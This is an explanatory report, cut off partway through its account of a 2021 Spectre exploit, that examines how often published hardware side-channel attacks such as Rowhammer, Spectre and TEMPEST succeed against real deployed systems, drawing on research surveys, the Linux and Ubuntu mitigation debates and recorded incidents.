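# How often published hardware side-channel attacks succeed against real deployed targets

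## What hardware side-channel attacks are and what counts as success

A hardware side-channel attack extracts data from a computer by measuring the physical effects of its computations. Every computation takes time, draws current and gives off a little heat, sound and radio noise, and some of these effects vary with the data. The attack can therefore succeed against a program with no mistakes, whereas most break-ins depend on a programming mistake or a password that somebody gave away. Research took off in the mid-1990s, when cryptographers showed that a program's running time could reveal a secret key. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, 2026) counted 218 attacks in 83 papers from leading conferences between 2014 and 2024, excluding papers devoted to Spectre, one of the best-known families of attack. There is far less evidence of criminals or spies using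 such attacks.

Before anyone can compare the two, some words need fixing, "success" above all.

### Leaks, signals and faults

A side channel leaks information through an effect that nobody designed for communication. The standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *side channel*, lists execution time, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as examples of what an attacker might observe. Anderson (2020), in *Side Channels*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, gives the everyday example of pizza deliveries to the Pentagon, which go up before a military operation. A person counting delivery riders learns that something is about to happen, even though nobody in the building has sent a message.

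In a covert channel, one program deliberately leaks information to another through something they share. For example, the sender can keep a disk busy to mean 1 and leave it idle to mean 0, while the receiver reads the bits by timing its own disk requests. Because a covert channel needs a cooperating sender, the attacker must already have software running where the secret is, and uses the channel only to get the secret out.

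In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the hardware so that it does something its makers did not intend. *On the Effect of Clock Frequency on Voltage and Electromagnetic Fault Injection* (2023) lists the usual tools, which include changes to the supply voltage, electromagnetic pulses and laser beams. Most of these require physical possession of the device. Rowhammer is different because ordinary software can cause it, by accessing rows of memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Many writers, including Anderson, still class Rowhammer as a side channel. There is some justification for this, since researchers showed in 2020 that the pattern of flipped bits can also reveal what the neighbouring memory holds.

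### How memory cells lose their charge

A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors sit in long rows. The charge leaks away, so the machine recharges every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. To read any bit, the machine must first open the whole row by switching the voltage on a wire that runs along it. *RowHammer* (Mutlu and Kim, 2019) describes what happens when a program makes the machine open and close one row repeatedly. Some capacitors in the adjacent rows leak much faster than normal and run down before the next recharge, so the values they store become wrong.

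The exact electrical cause is less certain. Mutlu and Kim, members of the group that first described the effect scientifically in 2014, offered three hypotheses, including electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring wires. At least two large manufacturers have confirmed all three as possible causes.

A Rowhammer attack flips a bit in memory that the attacking program has no permission to write to. A flip in a photo is useless to an attacker, but one in the page tables, which record which program may use which part of memory, can be very useful. In 2015, researchers at Google's Project Zero used such a flip to take over a whole machine. Most of an attacker's work is getting the flip to land somewhere useful. This is easier because a cell that has flipped once is very likely to flip again when attacked the same way. Some machines have error-correcting memory (ECC), which can repair a flipped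 bit before it does harm.

### How a processor leaves traces of work it threw away

When a program reaches a branch and the value that decides its direction has not yet arrived from memory, a modern processor guesses the direction, continues, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work still leaves traces, which Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare to the footprints of a hiker who takes the wrong path and turns back.

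The cache is a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. When the processor discards instructions it has already run, it does not remove any data they loaded into the cache. Data in the cache arrives a few nanoseconds sooner than data outside it. An attacker who can make the contents of the cache depend on a secret bit can therefore time a later access and infer the bit.

The Spectre family of attacks exploits these traces. According to *Meltdown and Spectre*, the website where the discoverers announced their findings in 2018, a Spectre attack tricks another program into reading parts of its own memory that it would not otherwise read. The related Meltdown attack breaks the barrier between ordinary programs and the operating system. Both attacks leak the victim's data a few bits at a time without changing it. The attacker's code normally has to run on the same processor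 as the victim, or even inside the same process, which specialists call co-location.

### How equipment gives itself away by sound and radio

A changing current in a wire produces radio waves. As a schoolboy in 1972, Anderson used an IBM computer that made a nearby radio whistle at a pitch that varied with the data. A classmate wrote programs that played tunes through the radio. The cable that carries the picture to a laptop's screen also emits radio waves. Sound can leak information too, because the keys on a keyboard don't all sound the same. These unintended signals are called emanations, and the US government calls their study and control TEMPEST.

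The attacker gets a weak, noisy signal and needs a receiver close by to pick it up. Jaikaran and Benson (2026), in *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum, put the outer limit for a radio antenna at about a mile, assuming good aim and little interference. For electromagnetic emissions picked up close to a device, they add that the attacker would probably need to know what type of device it is and where its data is going. The attacker can also capture only what the machine is handling at that moment, so a file that sits unopened on the disk produces no signal to record.

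### Four levels of success

A working attack reported in a paper can be anything from a bench test on a memory chip to a theft. This section distinguishes four levels of success.

1. **The attack works on equipment that the researchers prepared.** Mutlu and Kim's group put 129 memory modules in a purpose-built test rig and found Rowhammer errors in 110 of them.
2. **It works on unmodified commercial hardware with default settings.** Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPPYRAM*, cite an Android app with no special privileges that used Rowhammer to take full control of stock devices.
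3. **It works on a live service, with the researchers' own planted secret as the target.** Schwarzl and Pedersen placed a login token in a program of their own on Cloudflare, a company that runs customers' code on its servers, and read it out from another program at up to 12 bits a second.
4. **An attacker has used it against an unwilling victim.** In 1960, Anderson recounts, scientists in the British security service noticed a faint trace of the original text in the French embassy's enciphered traffic, and built equipment to recover it.

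Each step removes some help the researchers had at the previous one. On default settings, they lose the configuration that suited the attack. On a live service, they also face other customers' activity and any defences the operator runs. Against a real victim, the attacker must locate the secret and cannot check the stolen bits against the right answer. The attacker also needs a reason to prefer this method to an easier one. Attacks do not always reach these levels in order, however. British intelligence was exploiting leaked signals 25 years before Wim van Eck, a Dutch researcher, showed the public how to reconstruct a computer screen from a distance.

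Rowhammer results at one level are a poor guide to results at the next. On the test rig, bits flipped in 110 of 129 memory modules (85 percent). Heckel and colleagues later handed out USB sticks with an automatic test, which volunteers ran on their own computers between December 2024 and June 2025. Bits flipped on 93 of 822 systems (11.3 percent), and an attacker would still need to do more than flip a bit to take over a computer. Even the 11.3 percent figure does not quite describe computers in ordinary use, because the test system enabled a memory setting that victims' computers usually lack and that an attacker cannot normally enable without elevated privileges.

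The fall from 85 to 11 percent does not prove that memory has become safer, because the two tests covered different generations of hardware and measured different things. The rig measured a weakness in the hardware, while the volunteers' test measured how far current software can exploit that weakness unaided. On more than half of the volunteers' systems, the software failed at the preparatory step of working out how the machine lays out its memory. Heckel and colleagues blame the low figure more on the tools than on the chips, and better tools could raise it.

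Timing attacks are so sensitive to noise that Fayolle and colleagues judge results from a controlled laboratory and results from a cloud service impossible to compare meaningfully. A new generation of processors may also contain undocumented changes that stop an attack from working.

Financial loss is a poor guide to the level an attack has reached, because a demonstration alone can make defenders spend heavily. Anderson counts three or four side-channel attacks that caused multi-billion-dollar losses, but the examples are mostly costs of defence. NATO governments shielded equipment for decades, banks waited two or three years for safer smartcards, and chipmakers had to redesign their processors after Spectre.

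### Three readings of "how often"

One measure of how often these attacks succeed is the share of computers on which the attack works at all, such as the 11.3 percent above. This share depends heavily on who supplies the machines and which tools the testers use. Earlier Rowhammer studies that Heckel and colleagues review found 18 to 100 percent of memory modules vulnerable, in samples of about 30 to 40. The volunteers in Heckel and colleagues' own study came largely from conferences and online channels, so they are not a random sample of computer owners either.

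It can also be a question about attempts. Anderson describes an experiment in which a phone's motion sensor gave away what its owner was typing: while people walked about, the software identified 20 percent of PINs within five guesses. That is a success rate per attempt, and it can be high where the share of vulnerable machines is low. Rowhammer may well behave this way, since the same cells tend to flip again on a machine that is susceptible at all. For a single attempt on a machine picked at random, the two figures multiply:

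P(success) = P(machine is vulnerable) × P(attempt succeeds, given a vulnerable machine)

If 11 percent of machines were vulnerable and half of all attempts on those machines succeeded, about one attempt in 18 would work.

A definition of success also needs to specify what counts as one attempt. Schwarzl and Pedersen report an accuracy above 99 percent for the bits they read. If the accuracy were exactly 99 percent and errors were independent, the chance of reading a 256-bit secret key correctly in one pass would be 0.99 to the power of 256, or about 8 percent. The same attack would then have a success rate of 99 percent per bit but 8 percent per key, though repeated readings would improve the rate per key. Neither figure includes the work of getting onto the same server as the victim.

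The remaining reading is how many of the published attacks anyone has used. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (2025) reviews 32 papers on Rowhammer attacks, containing 48 experiments, and reports no known use outside academia. This number can't be calculated from the other two figures, because it depends on what attackers choose to do. A study of phone apps is a rare measure of both capability and use, though it covers leaks between apps rather than the three mechanisms above. Anderson reports that Joel Reardon and colleagues examined 88,000 apps in 2019 and found over 12,000 with the means to exploit side or covert channels, of which only 61 did so.

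Counts of real-world attacks include only the cases that became public. Jaikaran and Benson note that much about TEMPEST remains classified. The discoverers of Meltdown and Spectre wrote on their website that they didn't know whether anyone had abused the flaws, and that exploitation leaves no traces in traditional log files. Cloudflare is better placed than most to look for exploitation, and Schwarzl and Pedersen write that the company found no sign of it over three years. But the detector Cloudflare was running at the time missed Schwarzl and Pedersen's own attack.

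## The opposing views and the questions that divide them

Specialists disagree about why so few attacks have been recorded. Sceptics think the threat is mostly theoretical, while others think the attacks are practical but hardly anyone can detect them. Most of the argument has been about the Spectre family, because the defences against it slow down many computers that may never be attacked.

### The case that the threat is mostly theoretical

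The best-known sceptic is Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system and still makes the final decisions about its core, the kernel. In an email thread about a kernel change, he complained on 20 October 2024 of "buggy hardware and completely theoretical attacks" that had "never actually shown themselves to be used in practice" (Torvalds (2024), in *[PATCH] x86/uaccess*).

The thread was about a barrier, an instruction that stops the processor from running ahead while the kernel copies data from an ordinary program. Torvalds wanted a faster method. Cooper (2024), an engineer at the software company Citrix, had warned earlier that this method was unsafe on AMD processors. AMD had not given a clear answer, and another developer asked for a precaution until somebody knew for certain whether it was safe. Torvalds refused, arguing that the chipmakers should bear the burden of their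 own mistakes.

Part of the sceptical case is that defences slow systems down. Cooper said the barrier reduced performance by 7 percent, and Torvalds replied that he would prefer "to do nothing", on the assumption that nobody could trigger the AMD flaw. TechSpot (2024) also reported that the proposed changes would not work with a new Intel feature that lets programs store extra data in unused bits of a memory address. An Intel engineer replied that a patch to disable the feature until a more secure replacement was ready had never been merged.

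Torvalds was milder in practice than in the email. Three days later he was testing his own patch. The version he eventually committed, *x86/uaccess*, replaces the barrier with a faster operation that still protects Linux by turning any forbidden address into a useless one. An automated test measured a 2.6 percent performance gain on one benchmark.

Sceptics also argue that attackers have better options. A few weeks after Spectre and Meltdown were disclosed, antivirus testers found files containing the attacks in circulation. Virus Bulletin's *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre* (2018) noted that many had names like "MeltdownTest.exe", which suggested that their makers were not trying to conceal their purpose. The article said criminals were unlikely ever to use the attacks in large numbers, because reading memory does not let an intruder run programs on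 the victim's machine, and the files that most criminals want are on the disk. Four years later, Kaspersky's *Spectre vulnerability* still described most of the published attacks as unlikely to see real use.

### What Ubuntu switched off in 2025

Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, dropped some Spectre defences in 2025 with Intel's agreement. McKee (2025), a Canonical developer, recorded the change for version 25.10 in Ubuntu's public log in June, and in July logged it as a proposed update to the older, long-term version 24.04.

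The defences were in Intel's Compute Runtime, software that lets programs use an Intel graphics processor for general calculation. Canonical said it was dropping them because the kernel already defended against Spectre, and anyone running a modified kernel without that protection would see a warning. It concluded that the defences did not "offer enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff". Users could expect their programs to run up to 20 percent faster. According to Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance*, the packages Intel distributed already left these defences out.

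McKee acknowledged that the change could open security holes. Most of the researchers the news site Ars Technica consulted supported it anyway, according to a forum post quoting the article, *Ubuntu disables Intel GPU security mitigations*. The security writer Bruce Schneier also supported it. His blog post *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025) made the sceptical argument that the attacks are hard to get working, useful data is hard to extract, and there are "way easier ways to attack systems".

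Schneier's title makes the decision sound bigger than it was. The change affects only certain computing programs on Linux machines with Intel graphics, and PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20%* notes that no game uses this software. The kernel's defences stayed on. Canonical and Intel decided that a second layer of defence was not worth losing up to a fifth of the speed, which is a much weaker claim than saying Spectre is harmless. The same Ubuntu version also added Attack Vector Controls, which make processor defences easier for administrators to manage, according to UbuntuHandbook's *Ubuntu 25.10 Officially Released with Kernel 6.17 & GNOME 49* (2025). An owner can then give up some protection on a machine that runs only trusted programs while keeping it on other machines.

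Clive Robinson, a regular commenter, objected under Schneier's post that the trade-off makes sense only if researchers have already found the worst attacks of this kind, which nobody can show.

### The case that the threat is practical and undermeasured

VUSec, a security research group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, writes that after eight years of research the security community is "still doubtful" that these attacks matter in practice. The reasons it gives for this doubt are that an attacker needs expert knowledge of processors and very advanced techniques, has to share a physical processor with the victim, and gets slow and unreliable leakage.

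Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested on commercial clouds to address these doubts. According to their paper, *Rain*, nobody had reported a realistic attack on a real cloud using the older flaws. People had come to assume that other customers' activity would hide the signal, and that an attacker who knew nothing about the victim's system wouldn't know where to look. A laboratory result can't settle this, because critics can reply that the laboratory had too little background activity or that the researchers knew too much. On a commercial cloud, the researchers had only the access and information available to any paying customer. They read a web server's private key from a neighbouring virtual machine on Google's cloud, which they had set up themselves as the victim.

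Their wider case begins with hardware that nobody can fully repair, because the flaw is in the circuits and an update can only block the known ways of exploiting it. Hertogh and colleagues give the example of L1TF, an Intel flaw that researchers discovered in January 2018. The only complete remedy in software is to turn off a feature that virtual machines depend on for speed, and cloud companies find that too expensive. They use partial defences instead and keep the old processors in service for years.

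Partial defences depend on a judgement about what attackers can do, and that judgement can become outdated. When Linux developers chose their defence against L1TF, they knew it left a brief opening but doubted that anyone could exploit it in practice. VUSec's attack exploited that opening. The attack also needed a particular pattern in the code that divides a machine among customers. Google had tried to remove every instance of the pattern in 2020, but the researchers found one it had missed. Neither weakness had caused much concern because each was harmless alone.

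The attacks are also hard to detect. Over several months of tests, neither Amazon's monitoring nor Google's raised an alarm, although Google had been watching for some attacks of this type since 2018. Outsiders can seldom check for themselves. In its disclosure report, VUSec credits Google and Amazon with allowing the research and argues that cloud companies with closed policies put their customers at more risk.

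The reviewers who accepted the paper noted that the attack works only on old processors and so may not generalise, which weakens this case. Hertogh and colleagues reply that researchers keep finding similar flaws in newer chips, including one in AMD processors in 2025. That makes further attacks plausible, but nobody has shown this attack working on those chips. On Amazon's cloud, the same method reached no customer data because Amazon had already put customers' memory out of reach as a general precaution.

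### How much the two sides agree on

VUSec's researchers concede most of what sceptics such as Schneier say. The announcement of their WHY2025 talk, *Spectre in the real world* (2025), accepts that these flaws have had no significant real-world impact and are probably not much of a threat to regular users. An attacker first has to run code on the machine, and by then, according to the announcement, the owner probably has worse things than Spectre to worry about.

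The opposing sides also agree about costs and blame. Hertogh and colleagues call complete protection very expensive. Cooper, who warned about AMD, complained in the same thread that chipmakers sell ever more expensive processors that don't work safely, and Torvalds agreed "100%".

People disagree partly because they have different computers in mind. On a home computer or a company's own server, the owner decides what runs. A cloud company lets customers run whatever they like on shared hardware, so an attacker can meet the hardest precondition by paying for an ordinary account. A person could consistently support Ubuntu's decision for a workstation and VUSec's warning for a cloud. But four disagreements would remain even if everyone were talking about the same machine.

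### Is unrecorded use likely?

Sceptics treat the years without a confirmed Spectre attack as evidence that attackers don't bother. Their opponents answer that nobody would have noticed. How much the lack of cases proves depends on the chance that any one use becomes public. If attackers had used Spectre 100 times, and each use independently had a chance *d* of coming to light, then

P(no public case) = (1 − *d*)^100

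If *d* is 10 percent, the chance of hearing of no cases is about one in 38,000, so the lack of known cases would almost rule out use on that scale. If *d* is 1 percent, the chance is 37 percent, and the lack of known cases would be very weak evidence against it. Nobody has measured *d*. It is probably higher for criminals than for spies, because a theft often comes to light through what the thief does with the data.

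One well-documented case against a real victim, from a court file or a captured piece of malware, should change a sceptic's mind on this point. It is harder to say what would reassure VUSec, because a clean report is weak evidence if the monitor misses known attacks. A cloud company could measure how many attacks its monitor detects by having testers launch some without warning the staff. If the monitor caught nearly all of them and found no others across the whole fleet in a year, it would be unreasonable to keep believing that secret use is widespread on that cloud.

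### Do the preconditions hold on deployed machines?

An attack that needs an old processor matters only where old processors are still running. Hertogh and colleagues tried to estimate how common these processors are from the types of machine that Amazon and Google offer. Four of ten general-purpose Intel machine types at Amazon may use processors with the L1TF flaw, as may four of twenty at Google. But the companies don't publish how many computers they have of each type, so one type could include a handful or a vast number. The evidence on Rowhammer is a little better because of the volunteers' test.

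Independent testers could largely settle the matter by trying the attacks on a random sample of machines in use, on their normal settings. Sceptics should moderate their view if an attack took real secrets from current processors at several companies. Repeated failures by competent teams should count equally in the sceptics' favour, as should proof that the companies had retired the affected machines or had all adopted the precaution that protected Amazon's customers.

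### Will cheaper means stay available?

Schneier's argument depends on hardware attacks being harder than the alternatives, and that could change. If passwords became harder to steal and ordinary software harder to break into, attackers would have more reason to target the processor. Hardware attacks can also become easier. The expertise VUSec describes is mostly needed once, by whoever builds the attack. Amazon and Google both reproduced the group's results with its code, which suggests that later users need less skill than the builder. This evidence is limited, because both companies employ their own specialists and have since closed the hole.

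Investigators' reports on real break-ins are the natural place to look for evidence. The sceptical case would be much weaker if they described intruders turning to hardware attacks after ordinary methods failed, or criminals selling ready-made hardware attacks. If they instead showed that even the best-defended cloud customers still lose their data to stolen passwords and unpatched programs, VUSec's side should accept that attackers have little need of anything harder, at least for now.

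### Does an AI attacker change the answer?

An AI system might supply the expertise and patience that these attacks demand. But that would not give it access to the victim's processor or bring back an old flaw that newer chips no longer have, and AI might also make easier attacks cheaper. Sceptics would have reason to reconsider if an AI system, without expert help, built a working attack against an unfamiliar machine under controlled conditions for less than an ordinary break-in costs. The case for expecting AI to change how often these attacks succeed would be weaker if capable systems, free to choose their method in realistic tests, kept getting in through ordinary software flaws and stolen passwords.

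## How many attacks have been published and how they were tested

No single catalogue lists every published attack. Fayolle and colleagues made the most detailed count, finding 147 side-channel attacks and 71 covert channels in 83 papers. The covert channels, about a third of the 218 cases, had no victim because the researchers wrote both the program that sent the data and the program that received it. All 218 exploit a processor's microarchitecture, meaning internal parts that several programs share, such as the cache, so the count excludes attacks through radio or sound.

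### How the researchers chose and graded the papers

Fayolle and colleagues searched eight leading conferences, four on security and four on processor design, for papers published from 2014 to 2024. They started with 2014 because the Flush+Reload cache attack appeared that year and renewed interest in the field. They found 114 papers that evaluated a side channel or covert channel. They then removed those outside their scope, such as papers whose main contribution was breaking one particular encryption program, which left 83.

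The survey excludes papers solely about Spectre-class attacks because these attacks reuse existing side channels to read out the secret. Researchers tend to test these attacks differently, so the survey's percentages shouldn't be applied to them.

The team drew up a list of 19 flaws in testing and reporting. One researcher graded each paper, a second checked the grades, and all four discussed any case the two could not settle. Nobody graded their own work, and they resolved doubtful cases in the paper's favour. They judged each paper by its own claims, so a study of a feature found only in Apple's M1 chip was not marked down for testing only that chip. Every paper had flaws, with an average of 5.72 per paper, counting partial ones.

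The graders read the papers and looked through any published code, but they did not run the attacks. A bad grade therefore means the published evidence is weak, though the attack itself may still work.

### What the tests left out

Five of the 19 flaws are most relevant to whether an attack would work on somebody else's computer. The number of papers varies by flaw because some did not apply to every paper.

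| What the paper lacked | Papers it applied to | Lacking altogether | Lacking in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test of resistance to noise | 81 | 30 (37%) | 21 (26%) |
| A test on more than one platform | 82 | 17 (21%) | 0 |
| A test outside highly controlled conditions | 83 | 14 (17%) | 0 |
| The number of measurements the attack needs | 70 | 15 (21%) | 15 (21%) |
| Code or other material for reproducing the work | 83 | 41 (49%) | 20 (24%) |

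Noise is the effect of everything else the computer is doing, such as running other programs or handling network traffic. Only 30 of the 81 papers measured the effect of noise on all their attacks. This is the most serious gap, because computers in ordinary use are rarely free of noise. The graders checked only that a measurement existed, not how good it was.

An attack that wasn't tested under noise may still work under it. Fayolle and colleagues point to a covert channel from 2017 that carried tens of kilobytes a second under realistic cloud conditions, with no observable errors after correction. However, its designers built it to handle interference, and its sender cooperated with the receiver, whereas a side-channel attacker can't ask the victim to resend corrupted bits.

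A platform usually means a model of processor. A test on a single machine can't show whether an attack works on other models. Papers needed to test only two distinct platforms to meet this criterion, which is still a tiny sample of the processors in use. The evidence also leans towards Intel, since 78 percent of the papers tested at least one of its processors.

In the 14 papers with highly controlled tests, researchers ran their attacks only on equipment they had prepared. Some switched off system services, fixed the processor's speed or reserved part of the processor for the experiment. Others gave the attacker privileges that a real intruder would be unlikely to have. A paper was counted among the other 83 percent if it included at least one realistic test, even on the researchers' own machine, so that figure is not the share of papers that demonstrated attacks on deployed targets.

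A single measurement is rarely enough for an attack. If an attack needs thousands, the victim has to perform the same secret operation thousands of times while the attacker watches. A server that signs messages all day may do this, but a person who unlocks a file once a week will not. In 30 of the 70 papers where the question arose, a reader cannot fully tell which kind of victim the attack requires.

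Without published code, outsiders can't easily check a result or try the attack on other machines, so the reported success rate remains a finding from a single laboratory. Attackers also have to rebuild the method, which makes casual misuse less likely. Some researchers withhold code because no defence exists yet, which Fayolle and colleagues accept if the paper gives the reason. Code sharing has improved since conferences began inviting authors to submit their code for inspection, but more than half of the processor-design papers still come without any.

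Many of the programs attacked were also out of date. Of 41 attacks that recovered encryption keys by tracking which instructions a program ran, seven targeted GnuPG 1.4.13, an old version of the encryption program. Researchers reuse such targets because their weakness is well known, which makes them convenient for testing a new channel. A successful attack shows that the channel is precise enough to exploit that kind of weakness, but not that people running current software are exposed.

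In 71 of the 79 papers, the researchers made clear what each attack required, such as memory shared with the victim. Of the 15 papers claiming to defeat an existing defence, 14 properly tested the attack against it. Researchers are therefore much better at stating an attack's preconditions than at measuring how often it works once those preconditions are met.

### Counts of the attacks that the survey omits

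The Linux Kernel's *Hardware vulnerabilities*, a guide for people who run Linux machines, is one maintained list of Spectre-class flaws. Of its 18 entries, 13 describe processor flaws and five cover defences or settings. The newest flaw listed, VMScape, became public in September 2025. The list covers flaws that matter to Linux and groups them broadly, with a single entry for the original Spectre flaws and several later variants.

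A CVE number is a catalogue number that lets companies and administrators refer to the same vulnerability. GCVE's *Exposure of Sensitive Information during Transient Execution*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists only four records under that label, the latest from April 2026. Most known flaws of this type must be filed elsewhere, because *Unsupported CVEs*, a document from the spectre-meltdown-checker tool, lists more than 20 identifiers. The tool checks whether a computer has its Spectre defences in place, and the document covers only the cases that the tool does not check separately.

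Counts of published Rowhammer attacks depend on how complete an attack must be to be included. *Exploring the Horizon* (Naseredini, 2023) covers 42 papers on attacks, published between 2014 and 2022. A few of these are surveys or methods for testing memory, and only eight of the 42 appear in its list of attacks with public code. *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) counts only attacks on commercially available systems and lists 23, from 22 works.

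The narrower list is more useful for judging practicality because it records what access each attacker starts with. In 21 of the 23 attacks, the attacker already has code running on the target. In five of those, the code runs inside a web browser, which makes this requirement easier to meet. The other two attacks need no code on the target and work entirely through network traffic.

Covert channels across air gaps have to be counted from the research papers and their references. Together, *Mind The Gap* (2024), *RAMBO* (2024), *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) and *SmartAttack* (2025) describe or cite at least 25 named channels. The signals include radio waves from memory chips, noise from a screen, flickering drive lights, vibration, and heat passing between neighbouring computers. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) describes this research as still in its infancy and intended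 to demonstrate that transmission is possible. None of the 25 channels provides a way to get the necessary malicious software onto the isolated machine.

### Why these numbers do not add up

The counts of 218 attacks, 13 groups of flaws, 42 papers and 25 channels can't be added into a meaningful total because they measure different things. One paper can contain several attacks, and several papers can exploit one flaw. The figure of 218 also depends on Fayolle and colleagues' decision to merge attacks within a paper when their methods and targets were similar.

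Some work would also count twice. *DRAMA*, a 2016 paper on how computers arrange data in memory, is among both Fayolle and colleagues' 83 papers and Naseredini's 42. BranchScope, a 2018 attack on the part of the processor that guesses which way a branch will go, is among the 83 and also has a CVE number that spectre-meltdown-checker groups with the Spectre-class flaws. Four of the papers Naseredini lists combine Rowhammer with Spectre, so they belong in both columns.

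Identifiers are an especially poor measure of attacks because they exist to track fixes. Nine of those in spectre-meltdown-checker's document are variants or subsets of problems that the tool already checks under another number. A tenth was assigned because a programmer copying a Spectre defence into older versions of Linux put two lines in the wrong order, which undid the protection. BlindSide, by contrast, is a published attack with no identifier. One identifier can also have several names. In its 2018 table, CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, gave four names for a single form of the L1TF flaw.

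Researchers also disagree about where one type of attack ends and another begins. An earlier classification used "Spectre" for every attack that exploits a processor's wrong guess. *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) divides that group by whether the guess concerns something a program can see or something internal to the processor, so fewer attacks count as Spectre. *A Survey of Microarchitectural Side-channel Vulnerabilities, Attacks and Defenses in Cryptography* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) excludes Rowhammer because it alters the victim's data, but includes RAMBleed, a version that only reads the data.

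Anyone calculating the fraction of published attacks that have seen real use therefore has to state which total they are dividing by. A single confirmed theft would be one in 218 by one count and one in 23 by another. Comparisons are clearest within one family of attacks and one unit of counting, as with the 48 Rowhammer experiments mentioned earlier, none of which has a known use outside academia.

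### Why a new mechanism counts for more than a success rate

In the work that Fayolle and colleagues surveyed, a paper can be novel because it exploits a part of the processor that nobody had attacked before, improves a known technique, or moves an attack to a different design. A convincing demonstration is enough to establish any of these, so researchers don't have to find out what share of computers in use the attack would work on.

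The papers show signs of this incentive. In 36 percent, the researchers did not compare their attack with earlier ones, often because they had focused on a toy example to show that it was feasible. A fair comparison may require rebuilding someone else's attack from scratch, which takes a lot of engineering and earns little credit. Covert channels are well suited to showing feasibility because both ends cooperate and the result is a single impressive speed. They appear in 79 percent of the processor-design papers but only 56 percent of the security papers, and Fayolle and colleagues suspect that reviewers in the two fields expect different things.

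A success rate against deployed targets would be even harder to obtain, because a researcher would need access to a representative sample of other people's machines and permission to attack them. Few owners would agree, and attacking the machines without permission would be a crime in most countries.

Even the reforms that Fayolle and colleagues propose would only partly fill the gap, because an owner who wants to know the odds of losing a key would still need a different experiment. They want researchers to test under realistic noise and on several platforms, but above all to report how small an event a channel can detect and how often it can take a reading. They also advise reviewers of processor-design papers not to value a complete theft above a thorough evaluation. This makes sense for science, because stealing a key from one old program shows little about what the channel could do to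 another.

Researchers can fairly say that a proof of concept is meant to show that an attack is possible, so that somebody fixes the flaw, and not to measure how often the attack would succeed against deployed targets. Lou and colleagues hope their survey will inspire new attacks "and more importantly, propose new defense solutions". In one paper, Guri (2024), who has published many of the air-gap channels, tests a channel and then sets out countermeasures. One working attack also disproves a manufacturer's claim that a defence cannot be beaten, however rarely the attack would succeed elsewhere.

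There is good evidence that proofs of concept expose weak defences. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the memory industry's defences against Rowhammer were ineffective, which researchers discovered by repeatedly attacking them. In 2024, VUSec showed that Linux developers could not stop a Spectre variant just by restricting one kernel feature. The group found 1,511 other pieces of kernel code that an attacker could use instead.

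Companies do not always fix the flaws that researchers report. After researchers showed that an AMD instruction leaked information about the layout of the kernel's memory, AMD recommended no defence because the leak did not directly expose the kernel's data to other programs. AMD also plans no fix for two flaws disclosed in 2025 because it decided that the information they leak is not sensitive. The Linux company Red Hat closed its report on BranchScope as something it could not fix and left developers to protect the secrets in their own programs.

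## What real attackers have been recorded using

As of December 2026, no use of Rowhammer or a Spectre-class attack against an unwilling victim has been publicly confirmed. Intel's 2025 security notice *Branch Privilege Injection* says the company was "not aware of any real-world exploits of transient execution vulnerabilities", and its *Guidance for System Administrators to Mitigate Transient Execution Side Channel Issues* gives customers much the same assurance. Intel has a commercial interest in saying so. However, *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, written by Rowhammer specialists, also reports no known case, even though one would make such researchers' work look more important.

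New attacks still become public through research. In September 2026, VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, a Spectre attack on the parts of browsers and operating systems that translate programs while they run (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). The same month, *GPUThor*, an article by Root (2026) for the security company Kaspersky, described a much stronger form of Rowhammer against graphics processors. The researchers could crash the processors but had not shown that they could run their own code, and Root called such an attack on a server "largely theoretical".

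Two episodes, in 2018 and 2021, looked at first like exceptions.

### The 140 files of 2018

Spectre and Meltdown became public on 3 January 2018. Between 7 and 22 January, the antivirus testers AV-Test found 119 files connected with the flaws, according to Security Boulevard's *Meltdown/Spectre Update*, which carries an analysis by the security company Fortinet. A week later the count was 139. In *Malware based on Meltdown and Spectre could be coming soon*, Lilly concluded that real attacks would probably follow soon.

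Fortinet analysed every file it could obtain, about 83 percent of the total, and found that all of them came from test code researchers had published. It could not get the other 17 percent and suggested that confidentiality agreements might cover some of them. If the percentages refer to the first 119 files, Fortinet examined about 99, and its finding would not cover about 40 of the eventual 139.

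Fortinet's result is also about where the code came from, and a criminal could have started from the same public examples. Virus Bulletin looked for signs of intent and found two besides the candid file names. The files were not packed, although malware authors usually add layers of packing to hide a program's contents from scanners. Most of the files had also probably come from VirusTotal, a public website that checks uploads with many antivirus programs, whereas criminals tend to test their work on private services that promise not to share it.

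The lack of packing is weaker evidence than it seems. Virus Bulletin noted that a scan for Spectre code probably wouldn't find it inside a packed file, so the search would turn up mostly unpacked files even if criminals were also using packed ones. The alarm was premature, since most of the files were tests, but the search could not have revealed an attacker who took care to pack the code.

### A working Spectre tool with no known victim

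In February 2021, somebody uploaded a working Spectre exploit for Linux to VirusTotal. The French security researcher Julien Voisin described it in *Spectre exploits in the "wild"* (2021). There was also a Windows version, which Voisin did not examine. On a vulnerable machine in Voisin's lab, the Linux exploit took a couple of minutes to copy the protected file where Linux stores users' hashed passwords. None of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal had flagged it before Voisin's post.

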